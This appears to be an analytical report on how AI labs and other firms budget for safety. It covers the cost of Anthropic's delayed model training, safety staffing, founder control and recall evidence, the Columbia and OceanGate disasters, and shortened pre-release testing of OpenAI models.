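On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would move pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This may be the delay in the S-1 or a further one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the results "costly delays".

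Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of the cost. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz puts at 45% more than in the second. Average monthly revenue therefore rose from about $3.9 billion to $5.6 billion, or by $0.58 billion a month. Suppose that it goes on rising by the same amount each month and that a share s of the increase depends on new base models. If the next model comes out a month late, monthly revenue will be $0.58 billion × s lower than it would have been, until the company catches up. If catching up takes D months, the total loss is

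$0.58 billion × s × D

Both s and D are guesses, so the table gives a wide range.

| Assumption about new base models | s | D | Revenue lost to a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| They matter little, and Anthropic soon catches up | 25% | 3 months | $0.4 billion |
| They bring half the growth | 50% | 6 months | $1.7 billion |
| They bring all the growth, and catching up takes a year | 100% | 12 months | $7.0 billion |

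The lost profit is harder to estimate. At Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted operating margin of 11%, the middle estimate of $1.7 billion would mean about $0.2 billion of lost profit. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power whether it uses it or not, so if the spare capacity earned nothing, most of the $1.7 billion would be lost profit.

The calculation also assumes that a month's delay to pre-training postpones the release by a full month. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime, so the release could be delayed by less. The cost could be higher if customers moved to a competitor permanently. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

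Even the lowest figure in the table exceeds $270 million, the middle estimate of what Anthropic's safety computing cost in half a year. Time may well have been the most expensive part of its safety budget in 2026. An extra month of precautions costs a lab with sales rising this quickly far more than it costs a lab with flat sales, so the faster-growing lab has more reason to cut precautions short.

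Investors showed no sign of alarm at the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though a single day's price can move for many other reasons. Investors could have done little to prevent the delay, since the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

### How many people work on safety

The labs have been no more open about how many people work on safety. The Mint columnist asked four of them for numbers for her 2026 column. They declined, so she commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

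This count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague job titles, temporary research fellows and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. It probably also missed staff whose work is not visible online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none provided an alternative figure. Anthropic said that safety work was spread across its main teams and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number. xAI, now part of SpaceX, did not reply, and the estimate did not cover Meta.

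Anthropic has since moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following them in November 2026. Mint puts Anthropic's revenue per employee over the previous year at $6.6 million, which implies a workforce of a little over 5,000, so the second group alone was about 2% of the company.

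If Glass.ai's figure of 119 was about right, Anthropic has roughly doubled its safety staff. If the true number was several hundred, as Anthropic's objection may imply, the proportional increase is much smaller. Either way, the reassignment is probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than hiring the same number of newcomers would be, because it takes experienced people away from building the next model.

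### Proposals for a minimum share

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in 2024 that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% of computing power would have to rise more than fivefold to reach that level, if computing power is a fair measure of the budget. But safety research can need many people and few chips, in which case Anthropic's share of spending would be higher than its share of computing power.

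A fixed share also does not account for how dangerous a lab's models are. A third of the budget could be more than a small lab with harmless models needs, but too little for a lab whose next model might help someone build a weapon. A lab that falls short of the minimum can also close some or all of the gap by broadening its definition of safety spending. The lab in the example at the start of this section would need another 30 units under the narrowest definition, but only 9 under the broadest.

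In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies limit the computing power they use to make models more capable. Each company would log the chips and hours used for its computing work, the model involved and the purpose. It would then publish the share that went to capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%.

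This might be easier for a lab to accept than a large minimum for safety, because the lab could sell much of the computing power it took away from research. But it would not guarantee any increase in safety work. A lab would also still be tempted to relabel capabilities research as something else, and Dean and Larsen devote part of their proposal to what should count as capabilities research.

They concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but they argue that more auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, auditors could easily confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but not a safety share as small as the one Anthropic reported.

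## What founder control does to risk-taking

Founders run or control most of the frontier AI labs, so they often make the final decisions on safety budgets and release dates. They may trust their own judgement too much, hold enough votes to ignore a board that objects, or surround themselves with staff who believe in the mission and rarely oppose them. Any of these could lead a company to take more risk. But a founder with secure control can also accept missing a profit target to finish a test, while a hired chief executive might fear being fired for it.

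### Founders' confidence in their own judgement

Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founder chief executives with hired ones at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad US share index, between 2008 and 2012. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and were more likely to forecast profits that turned out too high. Their handling of stock options also suggested that they more often thought their company's shares were underpriced.

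Most of these signs of overconfidence could have another explanation. A founder may tweet cheerfully to attract customers, or keep stock options out of attachment to the company. The profit forecasts are harder to explain away, because later results showed they were wrong. Still, a founder could be too optimistic about sales but realistic about accidents, and Lee and colleagues did not study safety predictions. If the overconfidence extends to accidents, the spending model implies that the founder will unintentionally do too little safety work.

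Earlier surveys found unusual confidence among founders of firms that were, on average, two years old or less. Founders of large companies have had much longer to learn from their mistakes, and boards may have replaced some who did not adapt. The S&P 1500 result suggests that many founders stay overconfident anyway.

Founders also seem to take more business risks than hired chief executives. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* found this in a large survey of Chinese chief executives and attributed it to overconfidence. The gap was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board, which is surprising if formal power lets founders act on their confidence more freely. Perhaps hired executives also take more risks once they chair the board. But business risk is different from danger to customers, because a company can bet heavily on a new factory and still test its products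 thoroughly.

### Stock options and product safety

Many boards pay chief executives partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a company's shares cost $100. If it launches a product now, they are equally likely to rise to $130 or fall to $60. If it tests the product for longer, they stay at $100. Shareholders lose an average of $5 per share from an early launch, so they should prefer the tests. But an executive with an option to buy at $100 gains $30 per share if the launch goes well and loses nothing if it goes badly, an average gain of $15.

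*Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) tested whether stock options make executives less careful about product safety. The study covered 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2004 and 2011. Companies that had paid their chief executive more heavily in options over two years were more likely to recall a product in the following year. The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives.

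The effect of options was also weaker for founders. Gilroy (2015), in a University of Notre Dame article on the study, quotes Adam Wowak as saying that founders were "more or less immune" to it. NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, another summary, says only that options had less influence on them. Wowak suggests that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about large payouts. Another possible explanation is that founders often own many shares already, so they lose a lot of money if a risky launch fails.

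This result does not mean that founders sell safer products, because their companies could still have more recalls than those run by hired executives with few options. Suppose the yearly chance of a recall is 10% under hired executives with few options and 14% under those with many, but 13% under founders regardless of their options. Companies could probably weaken the effect of options on hired executives by paying them in shares that they must keep for several years.

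### Freedom from quarterly targets

Founders may be better placed than hired executives to accept lower profits now for a benefit that comes later. Fahlenbrach (2009) found that founder-run companies invest more in research and development and in capital such as buildings and equipment. Lee and colleagues put the differences at 22% and 38%, respectively. Longer planning horizons could explain the higher investment, but so could overconfidence, which would lead founders to expect too much from each project.

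Caskey and Ozel found that injuries were more common at companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts. A founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss has less reason to push workers harder or shorten tests to gain a few cents per share. However, founders' own profit forecasts are more often too high than non-founders' forecasts, and trying to meet them may put a company under the same pressure.

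Anthropic's founders are more constrained by their suppliers than by their shareholders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the company's non-cancellable commitments for chips and data centres at roughly $500 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $50 billion a year, or about 75% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The yearly cost would be higher if some of the contracts were shorter. The founders cannot use their votes to postpone these bills, and the need for revenue to pay them gives the company a reason to release its next model quickly.

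### Why recall counts can mislead

Recalls depend partly on how readily a company admits faults, so counting them can rank two firms in the wrong order, as these invented figures show.

| Firm | Dangerous faults it knows about | Share it announces | Recalls | Faults it leaves in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |

Firm B has fewer recalls although its products are far more dangerous. The cost of a recall also affects how readily a firm announces one. Tesla can fix many faults with a software update, which costs less than replacing parts.

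Mayo, Ball and Mills (2021), in *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry*, studied 125 listed American companies that had 307 new chief executives and made 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. Recalls were 77% more likely in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. Products probably do not become that much more dangerous whenever a new chief executive arrives. Mayo and colleagues think new executives recall products more readily because they can blame their predecessors, and the pattern was stronger when the predecessor had left in bad circumstances.

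If products were equally dangerous in both periods, long-serving executives issued only 56% as many recalls as new ones would have (1 ÷ 1.77). They may have left some faults unannounced. New executives may also have cleared a backlog of delayed recalls, which would explain part of the difference.

The blame explanation implies that founders may be reluctant to recall products throughout their tenure, because they never have a predecessor to blame. Mayo and colleagues give the example of John Foley, co-founder and chief executive of the exercise company Peloton, who was reluctant to recall its dangerous treadmills. He expected to be blamed for them, and he was. This is only one anecdote, though, and their statistics compare new executives with long-serving ones, not founders with hired executives.

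In a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, Jia (2024) studied chief executives who also chaired the board. They have some of a founder's power because nobody else sets the board's agenda. In 494 yearly records from 19 car firms between 1994 and 2019, firms had 31.75% fewer recalls when one person held both posts, after adjusting for differences such as board size, research spending and past recalls. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 8% to 49% fewer recalls.

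Jia argues that powerful executives are better able to fix quality problems. By Jia's estimates, a firm with average liquidity (cash and similar assets relative to short-term debts) had about 33% fewer recalls when its chief executive also chaired the board. The difference was 15% at a firm with liquidity one standard deviation below average and 47% at a firm one standard deviation above, which makes sense if executives used the available money to improve their cars.

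But a powerful executive could also find it easier to hide a fault. Voluntary recalls, taken alone, fell by about 34%, which could mean either that the cars were safer or that firms disclosed fewer faults. Recalls ordered by the regulator might help show which explanation is right, because they can expose faults that a firm has tried to ignore, but Jia did not estimate them separately.

The time a company takes to act on a fault may be a better measure of how it treats safety. In another part of the thesis, Jia examined how long car makers took to recall vehicles after the first customer complaint. When complaints were as varied as possible, recalls took about 291 days longer for less serious defects and 347 days longer for serious ones than when all complaints pointed to one kind of fault. Jia suggests that managers facing an unclear but expensive problem may wait to avoid responsibility.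 Comparing these delays under founders and hired executives would show more than comparing recall totals.

Makers of drugs and medical devices must tell the FDA when they became aware of a defect. Mills says they then take about 90 days on average to begin a recall. He and his co-authors want the consumer product regulator to collect the same information, which would make it harder for any executive to delay a recall unnoticed.

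### Founders and founding families

Research on family firms is also only indirect evidence about founders. In *Family firms and product recalls*, Martins and Pires examined how share prices reacted to 2,576 car recalls in the United States between January 2010 and June 2021. Prices fell less when a family firm made the recall, though very high levels of family ownership reversed this advantage. This shows that investors worried less about recalls at family firms, but Martins and Pires did not measure how often these firms made dangerous cars.

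A founder's heirs can also behave differently from the founder. In *Crisis Reveals Character*, Ahrens, Kowalzick and colleagues (2025) studied three decades of S&P 1500 companies whose profits had collapsed. Companies with a founder still involved recovered less well, while those with several members of the founding family but no founder were particularly well equipped to recover. Ahrens and colleagues think founders in a crisis try to save the company with bold, expensive measures and don't consult widely, because its failure would threaten their sense of identity. The founder's disadvantage shrank in the worst crises, where bold measures were more appropriate.

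Financial recovery is a different outcome from safety, but a founder who consults few people in a crisis could easily miss an engineer's warning. Ahrens and colleagues attribute the opposite traits to families, such as a wish for stability, so results for family firms should not be treated as results about founders.

| Research | Groups compared | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Founders and hired executives | Overconfidence |
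| *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* | Founders and hired executives | Business risk |
| Fahlenbrach | Founders and their successors | Investment |
| Wowak and colleagues | Founders and hired executives with different option pay | Recalls |
| Ahrens and colleagues | Companies with founders, founding families or neither | Financial recovery |
| Jia | Executives who chair the board and those who do not | Recalls |
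| Mayo and colleagues | New and long-serving executives | Voluntary recalls |
| Martins and Pires | Family firms and other firms | Share prices after recalls |

Of these studies, only the one by Wowak and colleagues both distinguished founders from other executives and measured product safety, and its finding about founders concerns the effect of stock options. The statistical evidence that founders make products more dangerous is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they are overconfident.

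### Who can overrule a founder at the AI labs

Elon Musk has unusually strong formal control of SpaceX, which bought his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. If Class B shares make up a fraction f of the total, their share of the votes is

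10f/(1 + 9f)

Someone who owned all the Class B shares would need just over 1/11 of the company, or about 9.1%, to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts Musk's voting power at SpaceX before the sale at 85.1%. Holders of Class B shares elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He would therefore have to vote against himself to be removed, as critics of the plan pointed out in a letter that Fortune (2026) describes.

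Even at companies with unequal voting rights, the board can usually dismiss the chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors who dismissed him, though they could still force him to do it publicly. At SpaceX, a worried board would have to persuade Musk himself. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, also gives its founders extra votes, but a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes the daily decisions, and his job depends on the founders.

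Anthropic divides power between its founders and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to know about AI safety, national security and public policy. They elect a majority of the directors and can remove them. The founders hold 50.1% of general shareholder votes through a single Class F share, which belongs to a company that all seven of them own. These votes help elect the remaining directors, but the share gives no right to profits.

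Suppose Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous. The trustees could elect directors willing to overrule or replace him, and the Class F share would not let the founders outvote the trustees on those seats. The founders could still block decisions that need general shareholder approval. Public shareholders could not settle the dispute, because the founders would outvote them.

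According to the Los Angeles Times column, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders and tried to change the company's course. Founder control could last a long time, since it ends about three years after fewer than three co-founders remain at the company. Until then, the trust is the main formal check on the founders, and its value depends on whether the trustees would use their power when needed.

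### The OpenAI board dispute

OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that formal power can have little effect. On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors supported his removal, and Altman owned no shares that he could have used to block it.

Within days of Sam Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless he came back. The threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. The employees had no vote on who ran the company, but their departure would have left the directors with very little to control. Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after the board dismissed him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

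Loyalty to Altman and to the mission probably influenced the employees, but the crisis also threatened a planned share sale that would have let many of them sell part of their holdings at a high price. The directors had also explained their decision poorly, so many employees may have thought it was wrong. The letter alone does not show which reason mattered most.

The dispute is weaker evidence about how much risk Altman was prepared to take. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not properly judge the company's risks, even though they were not trying to stop a particular launch.

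Staff who believe in a mission can limit a founder's power as well as add to it. If they joined because they cared about safety, they may refuse to work on a reckless launch or leave in protest, as Jan Leike did. If they are also hard to replace, the founder will find it harder to release a dangerous model. Like OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's trustees could not know beforehand whether the staff would side with them if they tried to remove a founder.

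### OceanGate

Stockton Rush, the co-founder and chief executive of the American company OceanGate, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. It imploded in June 2023, killing him and the four others on board. The US Coast Guard's August 2025 report concluded that the deaths were preventable. It said Rush had "exerted full control" over the company's operations and engineering decisions, according to Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*.

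The warnings were clear. Titan repeatedly went down to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for 650 metres, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Coast Guard thought the hull probably failed elsewhere, either at a glued joint or in the carbon fibre near the front, so the window is better evidence of how Rush treated limits than of what caused the implosion. He also ignored important inspections and data analyses, according to an Ars Technica (2025) article on the report.

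Rush overruled people whose job was to judge the danger. Tony Nissen, his former engineering director, testified in 2024 that OceanGate fired him after he refused to let Titan go to the Titanic in 2019. The Coast Guard found that the company had used firings to discourage staff from raising safety concerns, according to The Independent's *Titan sub disaster report latest* (2025).

Dismissals like these can make a founder's judgement look better than it is. Suppose four of ten engineers think a vessel is unsafe. If the founder fires two of them and the other two stop objecting, the remaining eight will all appear to agree, although nobody has changed their mind. The founder then hears less criticism and may become more confident.

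Rush's death also casts doubt on the idea that founders will be careful because they have so much to lose. He risked his own life on dives in Titan, so he had far more to lose from an accident than most executives do. Overconfidence explains his behavior better than the idea of an amoral calculator who profits while strangers take the risk. Greater personal liability would probably not have helped much if he did not believe the danger was real.

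The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* similarly found that OceanGate's organizational structure, internal power relations, and social and psychological factors had weakened its risk management. As a result, the company failed to identify and reduce important dangers in Titan's structure.

OceanGate is strong evidence that a founder can overrule engineers with fatal results, but it is an extreme example. The company was small, and it had exploited gaps in regulation to keep Titan outside the established rules for deep-sea vessels, according to gCaptain's summary of the Coast Guard findings. A car or aircraft maker could not avoid outside inspection so easily. The Coast Guard report, like other accident inquiries, also leaves out founders who overruled their engineers without harm.

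### Failures under hired managers

Companies without a founder in charge can also ignore danger. Boeing made serious mistakes in developing the 737 MAX, decades after its founder had left. Hired managers ran GM during the decade or so in which it failed to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch.

Ford fits this argument less well. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, was chief executive when the company launched the Pinto in 1970, and the family held 40% of the votes through special shares. Lee Iacocca, a hired manager, was the car's main champion. Because the Pinto involved both family control and professional management, it does not show what hired managers do when they answer only to ordinary shareholders.

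Boeing and GM show that disasters can happen without founder control, but founder control could still make a difference. Most large manufacturers have hired chief executives, so these companies would have most of the disasters even if founders' companies were somewhat riskier. Suppose that hired executives run 90 of 100 companies and founders run the other 10. If 9 of the 90 and 2 of the 10 have a fatal accident, most of the accidents happen under hired executives, but the founders' companies are twice as likely to have one (20% compared with 10%).

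Founder-controlled companies and those run by hired executives may also fail for different reasons. A hired executive who fears for their job may give in to investors or a deadline even though they know the engineers have a point. An independent chair, pay in shares that executives must keep, or a less demanding profit target could help prevent this. A founder like Rush may sincerely think the engineers are wrong, and will need someone with the power to overrule them.

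Following the same companies before and after their founders leave would be a fairer test of founder control than comparing famous disasters. Researchers would still have to account for why founders leave. Boards often replace them after something has gone wrong, and a new chief executive has an incentive to recall products quickly and blame the founder.

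## How deadlines and fast growth shorten testing

A chief executive who fixes a launch date can shorten a product's testing without deciding to do so. Testing usually comes near the end of a project, so it loses time when earlier work runs late.

### How a fixed date cuts testing

Suppose a firm schedules eight weeks to build a product and four weeks to test it before launch. If building takes three weeks longer than planned and the firm keeps the launch date, only one week is left for testing, so a 37.5% overrun in building time cuts testing time by 75%.

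More generally, suppose that building should take B weeks but overruns by a fraction g, and that the firm has planned T weeks of testing. The tests then lose this fraction of their time:

g·B/T

In the example, building is planned to take twice as long as testing, so every 10% overrun in building removes 20% of the testing time. A firm that plans ten weeks of building and two of testing would lose all its testing time if building ran over by 20%.

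The effect on safety depends on how quickly the tests find faults. Suppose a product starts with 16 serious faults, and each week testers find half of the remaining faults and engineers fix them.

| Overrun | Testing left | Serious faults at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 1 |
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 2 |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 |
| 3 weeks | 1 week | 8 |
| 4 weeks | None | 16 |

In practice the result may be worse, because repairs take time too. If testers find a fault the day before launch, managers have to choose between a delay and accepting the risk. Some tests also cannot be shortened, so a firm with one week left has to drop a three-week endurance test or launch before the test ends.

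Managers can recover some of the lost time by adding shifts, if they have enough trained people. They can also start testing before the product is finished, but engineers will keep changing it, so some results will apply to a version that no customer will use. Meanwhile, sales staff book advertising and promise customers a delivery date. Each promise makes a delay more expensive, so c, the cost of a unit of safety work in the spending model, rises just as testing starts.

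Some tests may still be unfinished on launch day. Suppose a firm planned eight tests and has completed five without a failure. Its managers can truthfully report that no test has failed. If the rule is to launch unless a test fails, the firm can launch as though it had passed the other three, whereas a rule that all eight must pass first would delay the launch.

### The space station deadline and Columbia

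The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a deadline for the International Space Station appears to have influenced how managers judged a similar loss of foam three months earlier.

NASA had planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing support from the White House and Congress if it missed the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the date an "artificial requirement" because it had simply come from a 2001 cost-saving plan. The date was realistic at first, and managers assumed they could move it if they had good reason. Then delays, including a technical problem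 that grounded the whole shuttle fleet in the summer of 2002, used up the spare time. To meet the date, NASA would have to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

Managers reduced the scope of some tests at Kennedy Space Center, ran more tasks in parallel, scheduled work over the holidays and began hiring a third shift. They skipped or deferred some tests they had previously called requirements. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's last mission, and the schedule left them little time to renew it. In December 2002 managers still expected Node 2 to be one to two months late, but they kept the official target and accepted extra risk to try to meet it.

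On 7 October 2002 the shuttle Atlantis lost a large piece of foam from the same part of the fuel tank that later shed foam on Columbia's flight. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required engineers to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had given every earlier known loss from that part this classification. This time they asked only for an analysis, due on 5 December, although the next launch was planned for 10 November. They later postponed the analysis until after Columbia's flight, so two shuttles flew before anyone finished it.

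If waiting for the answer had delayed the November flight beyond early December, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date.

NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again, although nobody had fixed the cause. The board later found that foam came off that area on about 10% of flights. At that rate, the chance of it happening at least once in two flights was 19% (1 − 0.9²), compared with about 2% at the safety office's rate.

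Senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure to meet the date. Staff in both the shuttle and station programmes disagreed, and the board concluded that the evidence supported them. It was more cautious about the effect on particular decisions, finding only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" them. Before October 2002, managers had last dealt with a known loss from this part of the tank in 1992, so a gradual change in attitudes over those ten years could also explain why they took the problem less seriously.

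Managers were thinking about the schedule during Columbia's last flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked about the foam strike mostly to find out what it meant for the next mission. The accident investigation board considered deadlines an important management tool, but recommended that NASA check them regularly to make sure managers had recognised any added risk and found it acceptable.

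### Toyota's growth and its recalls

Fast growth can also shorten testing, even without a fixed launch date. Suppose a car maker's output grows by 10% a year and its trained quality staff by 5%. After five years, the staff have about 21% less time for each car (1 − (1.05/1.10)⁵).

Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, gave a similar explanation for the company's recalls of 2009 and 2010, which covered 8.5 million cars according to WBUR's *Toyota CEO Apologizes For Recall, Accidents* (2010). He told a US House of Representatives committee that Toyota had grown faster than it could develop its people and organisation. In *Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda* (2010), he said the company's traditional priorities of safety first, quality second and volume third "became confused", and that staff could no longer stop, think and make improvements as much as before.

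Toyoda also said that a quality division in Japan made all recall decisions and had paid too little attention to the customer's point of view. This problem had little to do with growth, and better testing would not have solved it, because a firm can find a fault promptly and still be slow to recall the cars. He promised to give other regions a role in recall decisions and to appoint outside advisers.

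Toyoda's testimony is useful because company presidents seldom admit that their companies expanded too quickly. But he had become president only in June 2009, so he was largely describing his predecessors' decisions. Mayo and colleagues suggest that new chief executives find such admissions easier. Toyoda gave no figures for testing time or for quality staff per car.

US investigators traced the dangerous acceleration in Toyota's cars to accelerator pedals that could stick and floor mats that could trap the pedal. Many people suspected the electronic throttle, so the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked NASA engineers to examine it. In February 2011 the investigators reported finding no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous high-speed incidents, though NASA cautioned that this did not prove such a fault was impossible. These findings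 do not show that Toyota had shortened any particular test.

### Overtime and recalls at car plants

Production records allow a more systematic study of hurry in car making. Shah, Ball and Netessine (2017), in *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, linked assembly-line data from North American plants to later recalls for manufacturing faults. The data covered 32 plants and 80 models built by seven car makers between 2000 and 2006, according to Indiana University's *Overtime and adding options led to auto recalls costing $167 million* (2016).

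Building a car in a plant running above 100% of capacity was associated with more than eight additional recalls. Ball put the increase from consistent overtime at more than 300%. If both figures describe the same comparison, recalls rose from about three to about eleven. Four extra factory-installed options were associated with two more recalls. Building more models on the same line made no clear difference by itself, but was associated with more recalls when the plant was also very busy.

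Shah and colleagues suggest that tired workers make more mistakes and that inspectors under pressure miss them. Temporary staff may also work less accurately. If so, a plant that offers many options needs spare capacity, but companies often give managers a reason to use it up by rewarding efficiency.

The study shows an association, which the popularity of the cars could partly explain. A plant is more likely to run overtime when its cars sell well, and a fault in a popular car affects more drivers, who may report it sooner. The results also concern mistakes on the assembly line, so they provide little evidence about whether firms test new designs for long enough.

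The recall counts are more useful than the cost estimates. Shah and colleagues estimate that the eight recalls cost $167 million, or about $21 million each. The university's article says they assumed $200 per car and 10,000 cars per recall, which comes to only $2 million per recall. An average of about 100,000 cars would fit the totals better.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. The company's leaders had set the date, and safety staff felt pressure to meet it by rushing a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the tests took one week. One person familiar with the events said the company had "basically failed at the process".

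These details come from a Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, that relied mainly on anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated the story, but that is not independent confirmation. However, a representative of the team responsible for the tests partly confirmed the account by acknowledging that the timing had been "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though its spokesperson Lindsey Held conceded that the launch had been stressful, Windows Central reported.

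The party invitations show that people were preparing for the launch before anyone had a test result. A bad result would have meant cancelling a public plan as well as postponing a product. The reports do not establish that OpenAI missed a danger in GPT-4o.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one who called the approach "reckless".

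Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Windows Central reported that they discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. A one-week test at the same pace would have missed them. However, testers who already know what to look for could find the same capabilities much sooner in a later model. The comparison may also exaggerate how much testing time typically fell, because six months was the longest anyone had with GPT-4, while the 2025 figures are the short periods that some testers had.

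Critics also complained about which tests OpenAI ran. Testers can fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous it could become, which means training it further on specialised material such as biological data. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI's safety report for its o3-mini model gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", or intermediate versions, and then releasing a later version.

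OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It said there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also reported that its safety advisers had reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini, which it released that month, and concluded that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

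METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models can complete long tasks on their own, also evaluated o3 and o4-mini before release. It said it had done the work in "a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. METR expected that higher scores were possible if testers put in more effort. Unlike the anonymous complaints, this account came from a named organisation with direct knowledge of the tests, but METR did not say that the models were dangerous.

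### Outside testers in July 2026

More than a year later, some outside testers were still describing the same problem in Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They said they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model, with a limit on its use.

Such a limit can matter as much as the number of days. Suppose five groups share a connection that allows 2,000 test runs a day, and each group needs 10,000 runs. Each gets 400 a day and would need 25 days, but with five days of access it completes only 2,000. If a dangerous behaviour appears on average once in 1,000 runs, the chance that a group sees it at least once in n runs is

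1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is 33% after one day, 86% after five and more than 99.9% after 25. With five times as much computing power, each group would reach the 25-day result in five days.

Testing has also become more expensive as models have improved. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test using software flaws that nobody has made public. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test with 20 of them could therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

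Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because AI companies give testers access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, which may discourage them from complaining publicly. But they also have an interest in asking for more time and computing power than they strictly need. Axios did not say which companies had shortened their tests, so readers cannot tell from these accounts whether one lab was worse than another.

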